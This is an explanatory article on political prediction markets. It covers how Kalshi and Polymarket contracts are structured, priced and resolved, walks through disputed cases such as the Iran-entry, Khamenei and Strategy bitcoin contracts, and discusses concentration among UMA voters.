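# Prediction markets on policy outcomes: disputed resolutions, mispricing, and their use in AI governance

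## What a political contract is and how it pays out

A prediction market lets people buy and sell claims on future events. Each claim, or contract, pays $1 if a stated event is ruled to have happened and nothing if it is ruled not to have happened. The event can be an election result, an interest-rate decision, a football score or the passage of a bill. A contract's price moves between 0 and 100 cents, and newspapers and analysts commonly quote it as a probability, so a price of 40 cents is reported as "a 40% chance".

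The two dominant venues are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is a US exchange that received its federal licence in 2020. Polymarket started the same year, runs on a blockchain and takes payment in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. It has also opened a separate, smaller exchange for Americans. *SoK*, a survey of market designs (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), traces Polymarket's arrival in the mainstream news to the 2024 presidential campaign, when its odds favoured Donald Trump more than polls and conventional forecasts did.

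### From a bill to a listed contract

On January 9, 2025, Kalshi notified the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, that it would begin listing contracts two days later on whether a bill becomes law before a given date. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2025) is a template, with blanks for the bill, the date and the stage (passing the House, passing the Senate or becoming law). Kalshi could move that fast because an exchange may certify for itself that a new contract complies with the law and list it without waiting for approval, though the CFTC can still open a 90-day review of a contract it doubts. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, an overview for the American Institute for Boys and Men, report that exchanges used to list about five event contracts a year and certified about 1,600 in 2025.

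For interpreting prices, the important part of the filing is the rule, which defines what counts as Yes, the deadline and the source of evidence. Yes pays if the bill has become law "after Issuance and before" the chosen date. The evidence is the Library of Congress's record at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the day the contract expires, and later corrections do not count. The rule has a blank for the bill, which can be filled with a bill number or a description of the bill's content. A description leaves more room for argument. A later version, Kalshi's *BILL*, keeps these terms and cuts the smallest price step from a cent to a tenth of a cent.

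Polymarket has a contract of the same kind on the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto assets. Yes pays if both chambers pass the bill and it is signed into law by the end of December 31, 2026. ClearMarket's *Clarity Act signed into law in 2026*, a page that collects contract terms, listed the price at 58% in early June. A similar page, Orrery's *clarity act signed into law in 2026*, listed it at 21 cents in late August.

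### Yes shares, No shares and the dollar behind them

A Yes share pays $1 if the contract resolves Yes, and a No share pays $1 if it resolves No. One of each will therefore pay exactly $1 whatever the outcome, which keeps the sum of their prices close to $1 before the contract resolves. Suppose Yes traded at 60 cents and No at 45. On Polymarket, a trader can exchange $1 for a new pair of shares, so they could profit by selling pairs for $1.05 until the prices came down. If the two prices summed to 95 cents, the trader could instead buy one of each and exchange the pair for $1. Fees can make small price gaps unprofitable to trade, so the sum may differ slightly from $1.

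Kalshi produces the same result by matching bids. If one person bids 58 cents for Yes and another bids 42 cents for No, their bids add up to $1, and the exchange creates a contract funded by that money.

The venue already holds the payout, whichever way the contract resolves. Rahman and colleagues state this as a condition on the whole system: the money held must always cover the most the venue could owe under any outcome. With 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares outstanding, the venue holds $10,000 and owes $10,000 in both cases. A bookmaker, by contrast, only promises to pay. Shares are also easy to resell, because all Yes shares in a contract are identical, whatever their owners paid, while a bookmaker's customer gets a personal bet at the odds offered at the time. Someone who bought Yes on the Clarity Act at 58 cents in June could have sold at about 21 cents in August, taking a loss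 of about 37 cents a share instead of waiting for Congress to act.

### The order book and the spread

Both venues now match traders through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are offering to buy or sell. (Polymarket earlier used an automated market maker, a formula that quotes a price to anyone who asks.) Suppose the highest bid for Yes on the Clarity Act is 20 cents and the lowest asking price is 22. The 2-cent gap is the spread. Anyone who wants to trade immediately must buy at 22 or sell at 20. A patient buyer can instead post a bid at 21, known as a limit order, and wait for someone to accept it. A bid of 20 cents for Yes is also an offer of No at 80, since selling Yes at 20 leaves a trader in the same position as buying No at 80.

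A contract's "price" may mean the price of the last trade or the midpoint between the bid and the ask, and these can differ noticeably when the contract is rarely traded.

Many of the standing orders come from market makers, typically trading firms that post prices on both sides and hope to earn the spread. Gerlacher and Cohen explain that the job is risky because standing orders go stale when news breaks. If a Senate leader calls off a vote, the first person to read about it can sell Yes to whoever still has a bid at the old price. Exchanges compensate market makers with lower fees, rebates and faster data access, and Kalshi has an affiliated trading team that provides liquidity even at a loss. Traders who accept a standing price pay higher fees. On Kalshi's contracts about petrol prices, these range from 7 cents to $1.75 per 100 contracts. Fees are usually highest when the contract price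 is near 50 cents.

### Why people read the price as a probability

A trader who thinks a Yes ruling has probability q and buys a Yes share at price p expects to gain q − p before fees. If the price is 21 cents, someone who believes the chance is 30% expects to make 9 cents on each Yes share, and buys. Someone who believes it is 10% values a No share at 90 cents, can buy it for 79 cents, and expects to make 11 cents. Buying Yes pushes the Yes price up, and buying No pushes it down. When the two balance, the price is a kind of average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each is willing to commit.

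A weighted average of beliefs can be wrong. Whether contracts priced at 21 cents resolve Yes about 21% of the time, a property called calibration, has to be checked against data. But the market gives people a reason to correct errors, and sometimes the corrections can be observed. Rahman and colleagues examined a $44 million Polymarket contract from October 2024 on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Four pieces of fabricated evidence circulated, including a faked leak of the film's closing credits, and none moved prices materially. Most of the true information did, as did one informed guess that turned out to be wrong. The case is better as an illustration than as proof, because it covers a single contract and the evidence was graded in hindsight.

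Traders are paid according to the ruling, so a rational trader prices the chance that the contract resolves Yes under its rule. That may differ from the chance of the event in the contract's title. For most contracts the difference is too small to notice, but for contracts on policy the two chances can differ noticeably in ordinary circumstances.

The two rules above can give different results when a US bill becomes law without the president's signature. This happens if the president lets ten days pass (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session, or if Congress overrides a veto. Such a law counts as a Yes under Kalshi's wording, "become law", but as a No under a literal reading of Polymarket's, "signed into law". A headline would describe both contracts in the same words, but their prices could differ without either set of traders having misjudged Congress. Kalshi's 10:00 a.m. cut-off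 raises a smaller problem of the same sort, because if a president signs a bill the night before the deadline, the Library of Congress may not have recorded it by morning.

The difference is much larger in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, a rule for contracts on AI laws. A contract resolves to Yes only if a law imposes at least one of a short list of restrictions on products using large language models (the systems behind chatbots): a ban on creating them, limits on how developers train them, a bar on certain uses, or restrictions on trade in them with other countries. Most people would consider a law that made developers publish safety plans or report accidents to be AI legislation, but on its face it matches nothing on the list. The price therefore reflects the chance of a listed restriction, which is narrower than the chance that Congress "regulates AI."

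### From the event to the payment

Resolution is the decision, made after the event happens or the deadline passes, that the outcome is Yes or No. Settlement is the payment that follows.

Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts resolve. Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes the procedure as of April 2026. The exchange's markets team compares the filed rule with the named source, which for a bill is Congress.gov, and declares the outcome. Traders can press a button to request settlement, but the request is only a suggestion. Kalshi usually pays within hours, and the bill contract requires payment by the day after expiry unless Kalshi opens a review. Customers who buy through Robinhood or Coinbase are trading Kalshi's contracts, so Kalshi's ruling applies to them too.

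Polymarket's main international venue uses what is called an optimistic oracle, a procedure that accepts a proposed outcome unless someone objects in time. In Shepstone's account it goes as follows when nobody does:

1. A proposer submits an outcome, Yes or No, and posts a bond of $750.
2. A two-hour window opens in which anyone may challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size.
3. If the window closes without a challenge, the proposed outcome stands, and holders of the winning shares can redeem them for $1 each.

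After repeated challenges, the question goes to a vote of people who hold UMA, the token of the protocol that runs the oracle. Shepstone writes that anyone can make the initial proposal, but ClearMarket lists "Whitelisted Proposers" for the Clarity Act contract, so it seems that only approved accounts can make the initial proposal for that contract. None of this applies on Polymarket's US exchange, where the company's own markets team decides the outcome.

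According to Shepstone, roughly 98.5% of contracts on the international venue resolve without a token vote. That total includes many contracts on football results and bitcoin prices, which leave little to dispute, so it would be a mistake to apply the percentage to contracts on legislation.

Bill contracts also pay Yes and No on different schedules. If the bill becomes law in March, Kalshi moves the expiry forward and Yes holders collect in March. Holders of No generally have to wait for the deadline, because a failed bill can come back in the same Congress. *Senate Advances a College Sports Bill That Treats Event Contracts as Wagering* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the Clarity Act died in the Senate in mid-September 2026. The contract's deadline is still December 31. A trader who bought 100 No shares at 42 cents each in early June paid $42, and would receive $100 before fees if the contract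 resolves to No, about seven months after the purchase.

### Play money, and forecasts without trading

Some sites show similar percentages with no cash at stake. One of them, Manifold, is a prediction market that uses play money. Its users can write their own questions and normally resolve the ones they write, so the site covers many niche AI topics that no exchange would list, and the quality of the rules varies widely.

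Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and they score better when they put high probabilities on what then happens. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the US research organisation RAND, also collects probability estimates from a crowd, on questions chosen for their use to policymakers. Forecasters on these sites don't need a counterparty, so a question can have a forecast even when only a few dozen people care about it. As on Kalshi and Polymarket, each question has a written rule that defines what counts, somebody applies that rule, and the percentage refers to their ruling.

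### How big the venues are, and how much of it is politics

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, the month of the football World Cup final, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). Trading has kept growing, and Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which are bets that pay only if several outcomes all happen. The October figure of $123.6 billion across all prediction markets deserves less trust, because it comes from the investment firm a16z crypto as reported in an AI-written news item, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026).

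These totals greatly overstate the money at risk, because the usual measure counts every contract traded at its full $1. Someone who buys a share for 5 cents adds a dollar to the volume. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an industry estimate that US prediction markets took in the equivalent of $2 billion in stakes in March 2026, when Kalshi's sports contracts alone had a volume of just under $10 billion. Open interest, the value of positions that traders still hold, is smaller still. It fell from around $2 billion to $1.2 billion during July on the platforms covered in The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July*.

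Politics, including elections and geopolitics, made up 4% of trading volume on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket between July 2024 and spring 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Its share was much higher around the 2024 US election. In October and November of that year, it was 90% on Kalshi, which did not yet offer sports, and 65% on Polymarket.

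Most of the money in political contracts goes to elections, especially presidential ones. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports $8.5 billion in trading on the 2024 elections, $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms, and $3.1 billion already on the 2028 elections. Contracts on legislation trade far less. When Orrery recorded the Clarity Act contract at 21 cents, a day's trading in it came to about $30,000, even though a whole industry was following the bill.

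The legal position in the United States is unsettled. According to *State of Play* (Martin and Bogo-Ernst, 2026), the CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts as derivatives, a number of states treat sports contracts as unlicensed gambling, and a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026. In November the Senate passed a ban on contracts tied to war, terrorism and death, which still needs a House vote (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The CFTC has since published new rules on event contracts, Marquez (2026) reported on December 8 in *CFTC nominations approved by Senate as Kalshi wants SCOTUS to hold off*.

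## Reading the rules: disputes over contracts on political events

A contract pays out according to its rule, but traders and journalists often go by its title, such as "US forces enter Iran by April 30?". In most of the large disputes over political contracts in 2025 and 2026, people agreed on the main facts and argued over whether the rule covered them. The dollar figures below are trading volumes, so they overstate the money at risk.

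### Words with more than one ordinary meaning

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. He had mostly dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion, but before the deadline he appeared in an outfit that some people called a suit and others did not. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the contract first resolved to Yes on July 1. Traders disputed that outcome, holders of the UMA token voted on it, and after nine days the final ruling was No.

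A menswear expert told the magazine Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but also that "most people would not think of that as a suit". Expert opinion couldn't settle the dispute until someone decided whether to use the technical definition or the public's understanding. Critics of the ruling argued that enough reputable outlets had called the outfit a suit to amount to a consensus of credible reporting, which is the evidence Polymarket's rules often call for.

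The best argument for No was that UMA voters had ruled on the same question in May, when Zelenskyy wore a similar outfit, and decided it was not a suit. That ruling was a better guide to the July vote than fashion writers' opinions. Some losing traders alleged that large token holders had manipulated the result, though The Defiant found no proof.

Total volume was $242 million, and more than 57% of it, about $138 million, was traded in the last six days, after the contract should have resolved. By then nothing Zelenskyy wore could affect the outcome, so traders were betting on the vote and their prices were not a forecast about him.

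The rule was fairly precise in a superficially similar dispute over US forces entering Iran. In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, Polymarket had a contract on whether US forces would enter the country by April 30. On the night of April 4–5, a mission involving 155 aircraft and hundreds of special operations personnel rescued a US weapon systems officer hiding in a mountain crevice, according to Military Times' *Unregulated prediction market may endanger US national security, experts and lawmakers warn* (2026). The dispute was over whether the rescuers, who got in and out quickly, had "entered" Iran.

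The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026) quotes Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on No, as saying the contract was meant to measure the chance of "serious military intervention", by which he meant ground troops or a longer special-forces campaign. Many people who read the contract's title probably understood it the same way. Observers were using the contract to gauge whether the United States would send troops to seize Iran's uranium or its strategic islands.

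The text of the rule supports Yes. Struct's *US forces enter Iran by April 30*, a page of trading records, reproduces it. For a Yes, active US military personnel, including special operations forces, had to set foot on Iranian land. Intelligence operatives, contractors, advisers and officers on diplomatic visits did not count, and neither did flying over Iran or sailing into its waters. A note at the end excluded pilots who were shot down and anyone else who had not entered deliberately, but it counted deliberate entry for any operational purpose, including humanitarian ones.

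So the stranded airman did not make the contract a Yes, but the people who came for him did. The rule had no minimum number of troops and no minimum length of stay. Traders disputed the proposed Yes twice, and UMA voters upheld it on April 8. The last trades that Struct lists went through at 99.9 cents for Yes, and Orrery's *US forces enter Iran by April 30* has the closed contract at 100 cents. The ruling looks correct. Czarnocki's argument is about what the contract was for, and the rule had no clause about purpose for the voters to apply. (The volume of $269 million in The Week is higher than the $227 million Struct gives for the April 30 contract, perhaps because the larger figure takes in contracts with other deadlines.)

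Polymarket had used much narrower wording a year earlier, in a small contract that ran from June to December 2025 and had $704,000 in volume. Struct's *US forces in Iran in 2025* records the rule, under which a rescue like the one in April would probably not have led to a Yes resolution.

| | 2025 contract | April 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Regular US military personnel | Active US military personnel |
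| Special operations forces | Excluded | Included |
| Purpose of entry | Combat operations | Any deliberate operational purpose, including humanitarian ones |
| Entering only the airspace or waters | Does not count | Does not count |
| Likely ruling on a special-forces rescue | No | Yes |

A newspaper could have reported either price as the chance that US troops would enter Iran. Neither rule matches Czarnocki's idea of the question, since even a long campaign by special forces would not have counted under the older one. The April contract's price did not give the probability of a ground war in March 2026, because it also included the chance of a raid, a sabotage mission or a rescue. When any form of an event is enough to resolve a contract, the easiest form can account for much of the price.

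The wording also affected another contract. Struct's *Nothing ever happens April* covers a Polymarket contract that would resolve to "Something" if any of five events took place that month, including US forces entering Iran, oil reaching $200, and any change in US interest rates. A trader who had judged oil and interest rates correctly could still lose because of how voters read the word "enter".

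Polymarket also had a contract on which day the rescue would happen. After Representative Seth Moulton, a Marine Corps veteran, called the bet disgusting, the company took it down in less than three hours, saying the contract did not meet its integrity standards. Military Times reports that the bettors did not cash out.

### What counts as a deal

Many policy contracts ask whether two sides will reach an agreement by some date. Negotiators may announce an agreement in principle, finish the text, sign it, get it ratified and then bring it into force. Politicians like to announce success at the first stage. If the rule does not specify which stage counts, traders have to guess which one the voters who resolve the contract will accept.

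In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million contract on whether Donald Trump would secure a deal on rare earth minerals with Ukraine by the end of the month. Holders of the UMA token, who vote on disputed resolutions, resolved it Yes on March 25, although nobody had confirmed a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes from three wallets. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" and promised better safeguards, but refused refunds on the grounds that the contract had resolved according to protocol.

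Better wording, such as requiring both governments to confirm a signed text, would have helped a little. But the simplest reading of the rule was correct in this case, and people who traded on it lost their money. The Defiant later described the contract as "prematurely and incorrectly settled". The false Yes also stays in the record, so a researcher who compares Polymarket's prices with its rulings, without checking what happened, will count it as a deal that went through in March.

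The peace deal of June 2026 is a harder case, and traders had bet much more money on it. Polymarket offered a deadline series, meaning several contracts on one event that differ only in their end date. Each was a bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by that date. The agreement had to indicate explicitly that hostilities between the two countries "have ended or will permanently cease", or clearly signal a lasting end to them. Temporary arrangements did not qualify.

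On June 14 Trump wrote that the deal with Iran "is now complete". A memorandum of understanding followed on June 15, the last day of one of the contracts, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two countries had finalised it. Traders disputed whether the memorandum was the kind of deal the rule covered. *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (The Block, 2026) and *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) set out the arguments.

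Holders of Yes pointed out that both governments had confirmed the agreement before the deadline, and that public statements had described it as a permanent end to military operations. Holders of No replied that the agreement contained a 60-day ceasefire, reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, and left sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme to later talks, and that nobody had signed a final document. On June 17, during the vote, Trump seemed to side with the No holders when he told reporters that the agreement was a memorandum of understanding and that, if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

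On balance, that remark helps the No side's case only slightly. It came after the deadline, and the rule was about what the agreement indicated, which a president's later mood does not change. The 60-day terms are a better objection, because a ceasefire with an end date looks like exactly the temporary arrangement that the rule excluded. Still, more than 99% of the voting power cast had gone to Yes when The Block published its report on June 17, so the June 15 contract almost certainly resolved Yes.

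The reported sums differ because the $120 million is the volume of the June 15 contract alone, while the $354 million in Chepkova covers all the contracts on a US–Iran peace deal. The body of that article, though, gives "more than $345 million".

Before the announcement, traders thought a deal by June 15 was unlikely. Two listings on Struct showed Yes at about 4 cents around June 9 and at 15 cents a day or so later, when the contract's volume had reached $23 million. So about four-fifths of the eventual trading came in the final week, much of it probably after the memorandum was public. Polymarket keeps a contract open during a dispute, and Chepkova notes that people can then trade on how the voters will rule.

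The word "permanent" in the title is easy to misread. The agreement had to declare a permanent end to hostilities, but the peace did not have to last. If two governments made that declaration and resumed fighting months later, the contract would still resolve to Yes. An analyst who wanted to estimate the chance of a durable peace needed a different contract, such as one on whether either country would strike the other before the end of the year.

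Earlier contracts on a ceasefire between the same two countries had led to a similar dispute in April. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $170 million in trading on them and renewed doubts about whether the platforms could settle such questions without dispute.

### An exception that few traders noticed

On January 8, 2026, Kalshi opened a series of contracts titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". According to the summary on the trading page, one contract would resolve Yes if Iran's leader "leaves office before March 1, 2026", and others had the same terms with deadlines of April 1 and later. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. Anyone who had read only the summary would have expected every Yes share to pay $1.

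Under Kalshi's full rules, if a leader "leaves solely because they have died", the exchange sets the payout from the contract's last traded price before the death. Kalshi set the payout for the April 1 contract at 29 cents, so holders received 29 cents for each Yes contract and 71 cents for each No contract, instead of the usual $1 or nothing. Trading volume across the series had reached about $54 million.

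A clause like this changes what the price means, and a little algebra shows how much. Call r the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, d the chance that the leader dies in office before then, and P the price of a Yes share. Leaving alive pays $1. Dying pays whatever the price was just before, which is roughly P if the price has been steady. So:

P = r + d × P, which gives P = r / (1 − d)

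Suppose r is 8% and d is 20%. The chance that the leader is out by the deadline is 28%, but a Yes share is worth only 10 cents. The risk of death barely affects the price, which now gives the chance that the leader leaves alive, assuming the leader does not die first. Traders who had missed the clause would pay up to 28 cents. The real price would fall between the two, depending on how many people had read the full rules, and an outside observer could not tell where in that range it fell.

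Risch and Gliksman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by two of the traders, lists what each of them bought and when. At 12:23 p.m. on February 28, the day of the attack, as reports of the strikes spread, Yonatan Gliksman paid about 7.5 cents a share for Yes on the contract that Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" by March 1. At 2:51 p.m., eight minutes before Kalshi halted trading, the price was 6.4 cents, which would normally imply about a 6% chance, even though Khamenei was already dead. The most likely explanation is that other traders knew the clause and expected Yes to pay only a few cents.

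While news of Khamenei's death was coming out, Kalshi's official X account announced that the odds of his being "out as Supreme Leader" had "surged to 68%". The post presented this figure, which presumably came from a contract with a later deadline, as a simple probability that Khamenei was out. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, shared the post.

Adam Risch and Gliksman sued in California on March 5, and Itay Golan, another trader, sued in New York on March 24. The plaintiffs in both suits seek to represent everyone in the same position. Golan held 1,436 Yes shares in the April 1 contract, which he had bought for about 40 cents each. He received $416.44, but would have received $1,436 if the contract had simply resolved to Yes. Gliksman had spent about $100 on the day of the attack and expected to receive $1,451.

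Their main argument is that Kalshi did not adequately disclose the exception for death. The summary mentioned no exception, they contend, and a reasonable customer would take "leaves office" to include dying. They believe that Kalshi put a prominent warning on the trading page only after the strikes had begun. They also argue that the exception defeated the purpose of the contract, because death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office while an American fleet was gathering off Iran. And they object that Kalshi kept accepting orders and advertising the contract for hours after it had reason to know that Yes would not pay in full.

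Golan's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that Kalshi explained the payout inconsistently, telling Golan both that the contract had settled at 29 cents and that at 1:14 a.m. the price had been 2 cents for Yes and 98 for No. The two figures may refer to different contracts. The 2 cents would make sense as the price of the March 1 contract, which had only a day to run, and the 29 cents as the price of the April one. Even so, Kalshi should have made clear to the customer which contract each price referred to.

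The plaintiffs quote Kalshi's response from its emails and Mansour's posts. The company said the method of payment had been "clear in our rules". It said it does not offer contracts that settle on death, and that the clause exists to stop people profiting from a death. It conceded that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules" and that it should display them better. It refunded trading fees and offered to reimburse people who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. Mansour promised to make such clauses more prominent. The plaintiffs treat Kalshi's apology as an admission.

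Kalshi's reading of the clause seems strong, since the words plainly cover what happened. The plaintiffs have a better case on how the company presented the clause, though some doubt remains because they do not know exactly when it first appeared on the page and expect to establish that through the court's disclosure process. Gliksman's purchases may also weaken their case, because a person who buys at 6 cents while the news is reporting that the event has happened ought to wonder why anybody is selling. *CATrends*, a list of lawsuits kept by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, shows both suits as pending.

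Polymarket had its own contract on whether Khamenei would be out by February 28, and traders there had a different argument. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on March 3 that more than $115 million had gone into the contract since mid-January and that nobody had been paid yet, because traders were still contesting the timeline of the attack. When a deadline falls on the day of the event, the payout can depend on the hour and the time zone.

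The two venues had also disagreed a few weeks earlier over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing on stage at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket ruled that it was, while Kalshi avoided the question and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). When Kalshi and Polymarket show different prices for what looks like one event, the cause may be a difference in their rules rather than a mistake by either set of traders.

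### When something happened, and when people found out

A dispute about bitcoin raises a problem that also comes up with laws. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any of it by May 31, 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1.

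The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes the two readings. Holders of Yes argued that the contract was about when the company sold, and the filing gave dates in May. Holders of No argued that nobody could have confirmed a sale by the deadline. Two proposals to resolve the contract as No drew challenges, which sent the question to a vote. Polymarket then posted a clarification, a note added to a rule after trading has begun. In it, Polymarket told voters that no filing, blockchain data or credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify."

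The Block reports that Yes was trading at about 12 cents by then and that the contract resolved No. The June 30 and December 31 contracts on the same company had already resolved Yes without dispute. Strategy first sold bitcoin in May, but the rulings together imply that it first sold in June.

The clarification effectively decided the outcome, because it settled the only question the two sides disagreed on. It may have been defensible, since a rule that accepts late evidence has to allow some time for it after the deadline, and somebody has to decide how much. But a trader who bought Yes in May, correctly guessing that the company was selling, could not have known what Polymarket would decide in June.

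A law can likewise appear in the official record some time after it is signed. Kalshi's 10:00 a.m. cut-off for bills can exclude a late signing, but traders can anticipate this. If a rule requires only that the president sign by a given date, it is unclear whether evidence that arrives after that date counts. The Strategy ruling suggests that it may not on Polymarket. The risk is greater when the first record of an event is confidential, such as a company's mandatory accident report to a regulator that publishes nothing for months.

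### Questions to put to a rule

Before relying on a price, find the full text of the rule, including any notes, and try to answer these:

1. What is the smallest event that would count as Yes? For "US forces enter Iran", a short rescue mission was enough.
2. Which word might two sensible people apply differently, and does the rule define it? The Zelenskyy contract turned on "suit", and even a menswear expert could see it both ways.
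3. Have the same people already ruled on a similar question? UMA voters had turned down a similar outfit in May, two months before the vote on the larger contract.
4. If the contract is about an agreement, what stage must it reach, and does it have to last? A memorandum with 60-day terms appears to have satisfied the rule on a "permanent" peace.
5. Does the full text contain an exception that the summary leaves out? Kalshi's clause on death turned an expected $1 into 29 cents.
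6. Does the proof have to appear before the deadline, or only the event? Strategy sold its bitcoin in time and disclosed the sale a day late.
7. In which time zone does the deadline fall, and could the event happen on the last day? Polymarket's traders were still arguing over the timing of Khamenei's death three days later.
8. Has the venue added a note since trading began? Polymarket's note on the Strategy contract favoured No while the vote was still to come.
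9. Who makes the ruling, and can anyone reverse a bad one? The minerals contract paid out on a deal that nobody had confirmed, and Polymarket gave no refunds.

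## Finding out who decides a disputed contract

On Polymarket's international venue, holders of the UMA token vote on a contract only after traders have challenged two proposed outcomes in a row. On Kalshi, staff make every ruling, including those on disputed contracts. In practice, Polymarket can steer a vote by issuing a clarification, and Kalshi can decline to choose between Yes and No.

### From the first challenge to the final ruling

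A Polymarket contract that goes all the way to a vote passes through these steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome, and someone else challenges it within the two-hour window.
2. The challenge cancels the proposal, and the software behind the contract automatically asks the oracle again.
3. A second proposal opens a second window. If nobody challenges this one, it stands and there is no vote.
4. If somebody does, UMA holders vote. They first submit sealed votes and later reveal them, and their voting power depends on how many tokens they have staked. The news site CTech puts the length of a vote at 48 to 72 hours.
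5. The result can be Yes, No or an even split, in which every share pays 50 cents. An answer of "too early" pays nobody and sends the question round again.

The first challenge is an easy way to stop careless proposals. If someone proposes Yes on a bill that the president has not signed yet, one challenge blocks the proposal, and the next proposer can wait to see whether the president signs.

Most disputes end at that stage. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, rebuilt the oracle's history from blockchain records up to the end of November 2025 and counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Only 253 of these disputes were challenges to a replacement proposal, the kind that normally leads to a vote. The median wait for a replacement proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the software version. After a second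 challenge, the median wait for settlement was roughly three to four days.

These counts suggest that Shepstone's figure of 98.5% is the share of contracts that nobody challenges, although Shepstone gives it as the share that resolve without a token vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports a matching figure, that traders dispute 1.5% of proposals. Far fewer reach a vote. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that 0.2% of contracts do, according to a summary on the investor site Webull. In Nechepurenko's data, the 253 second challenges come to 0.14% of the questions that had reached the oracle.

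Since August 2025, many contracts have used a version of the oracle that can restrict who proposes outcomes to approved accounts. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals in that version, and five addresses made 71%. This is probably less worrying than concentration among voters, because others can still challenge a proposal. The 64 challenges that month came from 39 addresses, and among contracts that had settled, 99.9% of first proposals matched the final outcome.

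### Clarifications and precedents

Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications on 1,350 of about 185,000 questions. Most appeared before anyone had proposed an outcome, but about 9% came after the question had gone back to the oracle, usually because of a challenge. At that point a clarification can decide the case. According to Polymarket's documentation, a clarification should not change a question's fundamental intent, but this rule does little to limit clarifications when the two sides disagree about the intent.

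After Polymarket posted its note on the Strategy bitcoin contract, 98.6% of the voting power went to No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader complained that Polymarket had changed the rules and that the voters had to follow. Whether or not the note was justified, the trader seems right that Polymarket decided the outcome.

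Polymarket has also rejected a UMA vote outright, on its June 2024 contracts about whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in a crypto token called DJT. The voters had overwhelmingly found that the evidence did not suggest he was. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told the crypto news site DL News that they "acted honestly" and had chosen "the least bad answer in a difficult situation". Nine months later, Polymarket let the Yes ruling on the Ukrainian minerals deal stand although nobody had confirmed a deal, which is hard to reconcile with its decision on the DJT contracts.

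The software lets administrators pause a contract, reset it or, after a safety period, resolve it by hand. They rarely use these powers. Nechepurenko's records contain 17 pauses or flags and 10 administrative actions in total, so a trader who loses a vote cannot count on administrators to intervene.

Earlier rulings don't bind UMA voters, but voters have a financial reason to follow them. UMA takes tokens from people who vote against the winning side. Suppose a voter reads a rule and concludes that No is correct, but expects most of the voting power to go to Yes. An honest vote for No will probably cost that voter money. A precedent, such as the May ruling in the suit case, tells everyone how the others are likely to vote, and so does a clarification or a chatroom discussion. (Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes voters thrashing out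 outcomes in an online chatroom.)

These penalties would produce lopsided results like the 98.6% in the Strategy vote. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the rule was clear, because many voters may have been predicting how others would vote.

### Voters with money on the outcome

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal compared UMA voting records with Polymarket accounts. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal found direct links to Polymarket accounts for at least 60% of active UMA voters. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the disputed contract. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* (Outlook Money) reports that Bloomberg looked at three years of votes and found that nine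 wallets had cast roughly half of them.

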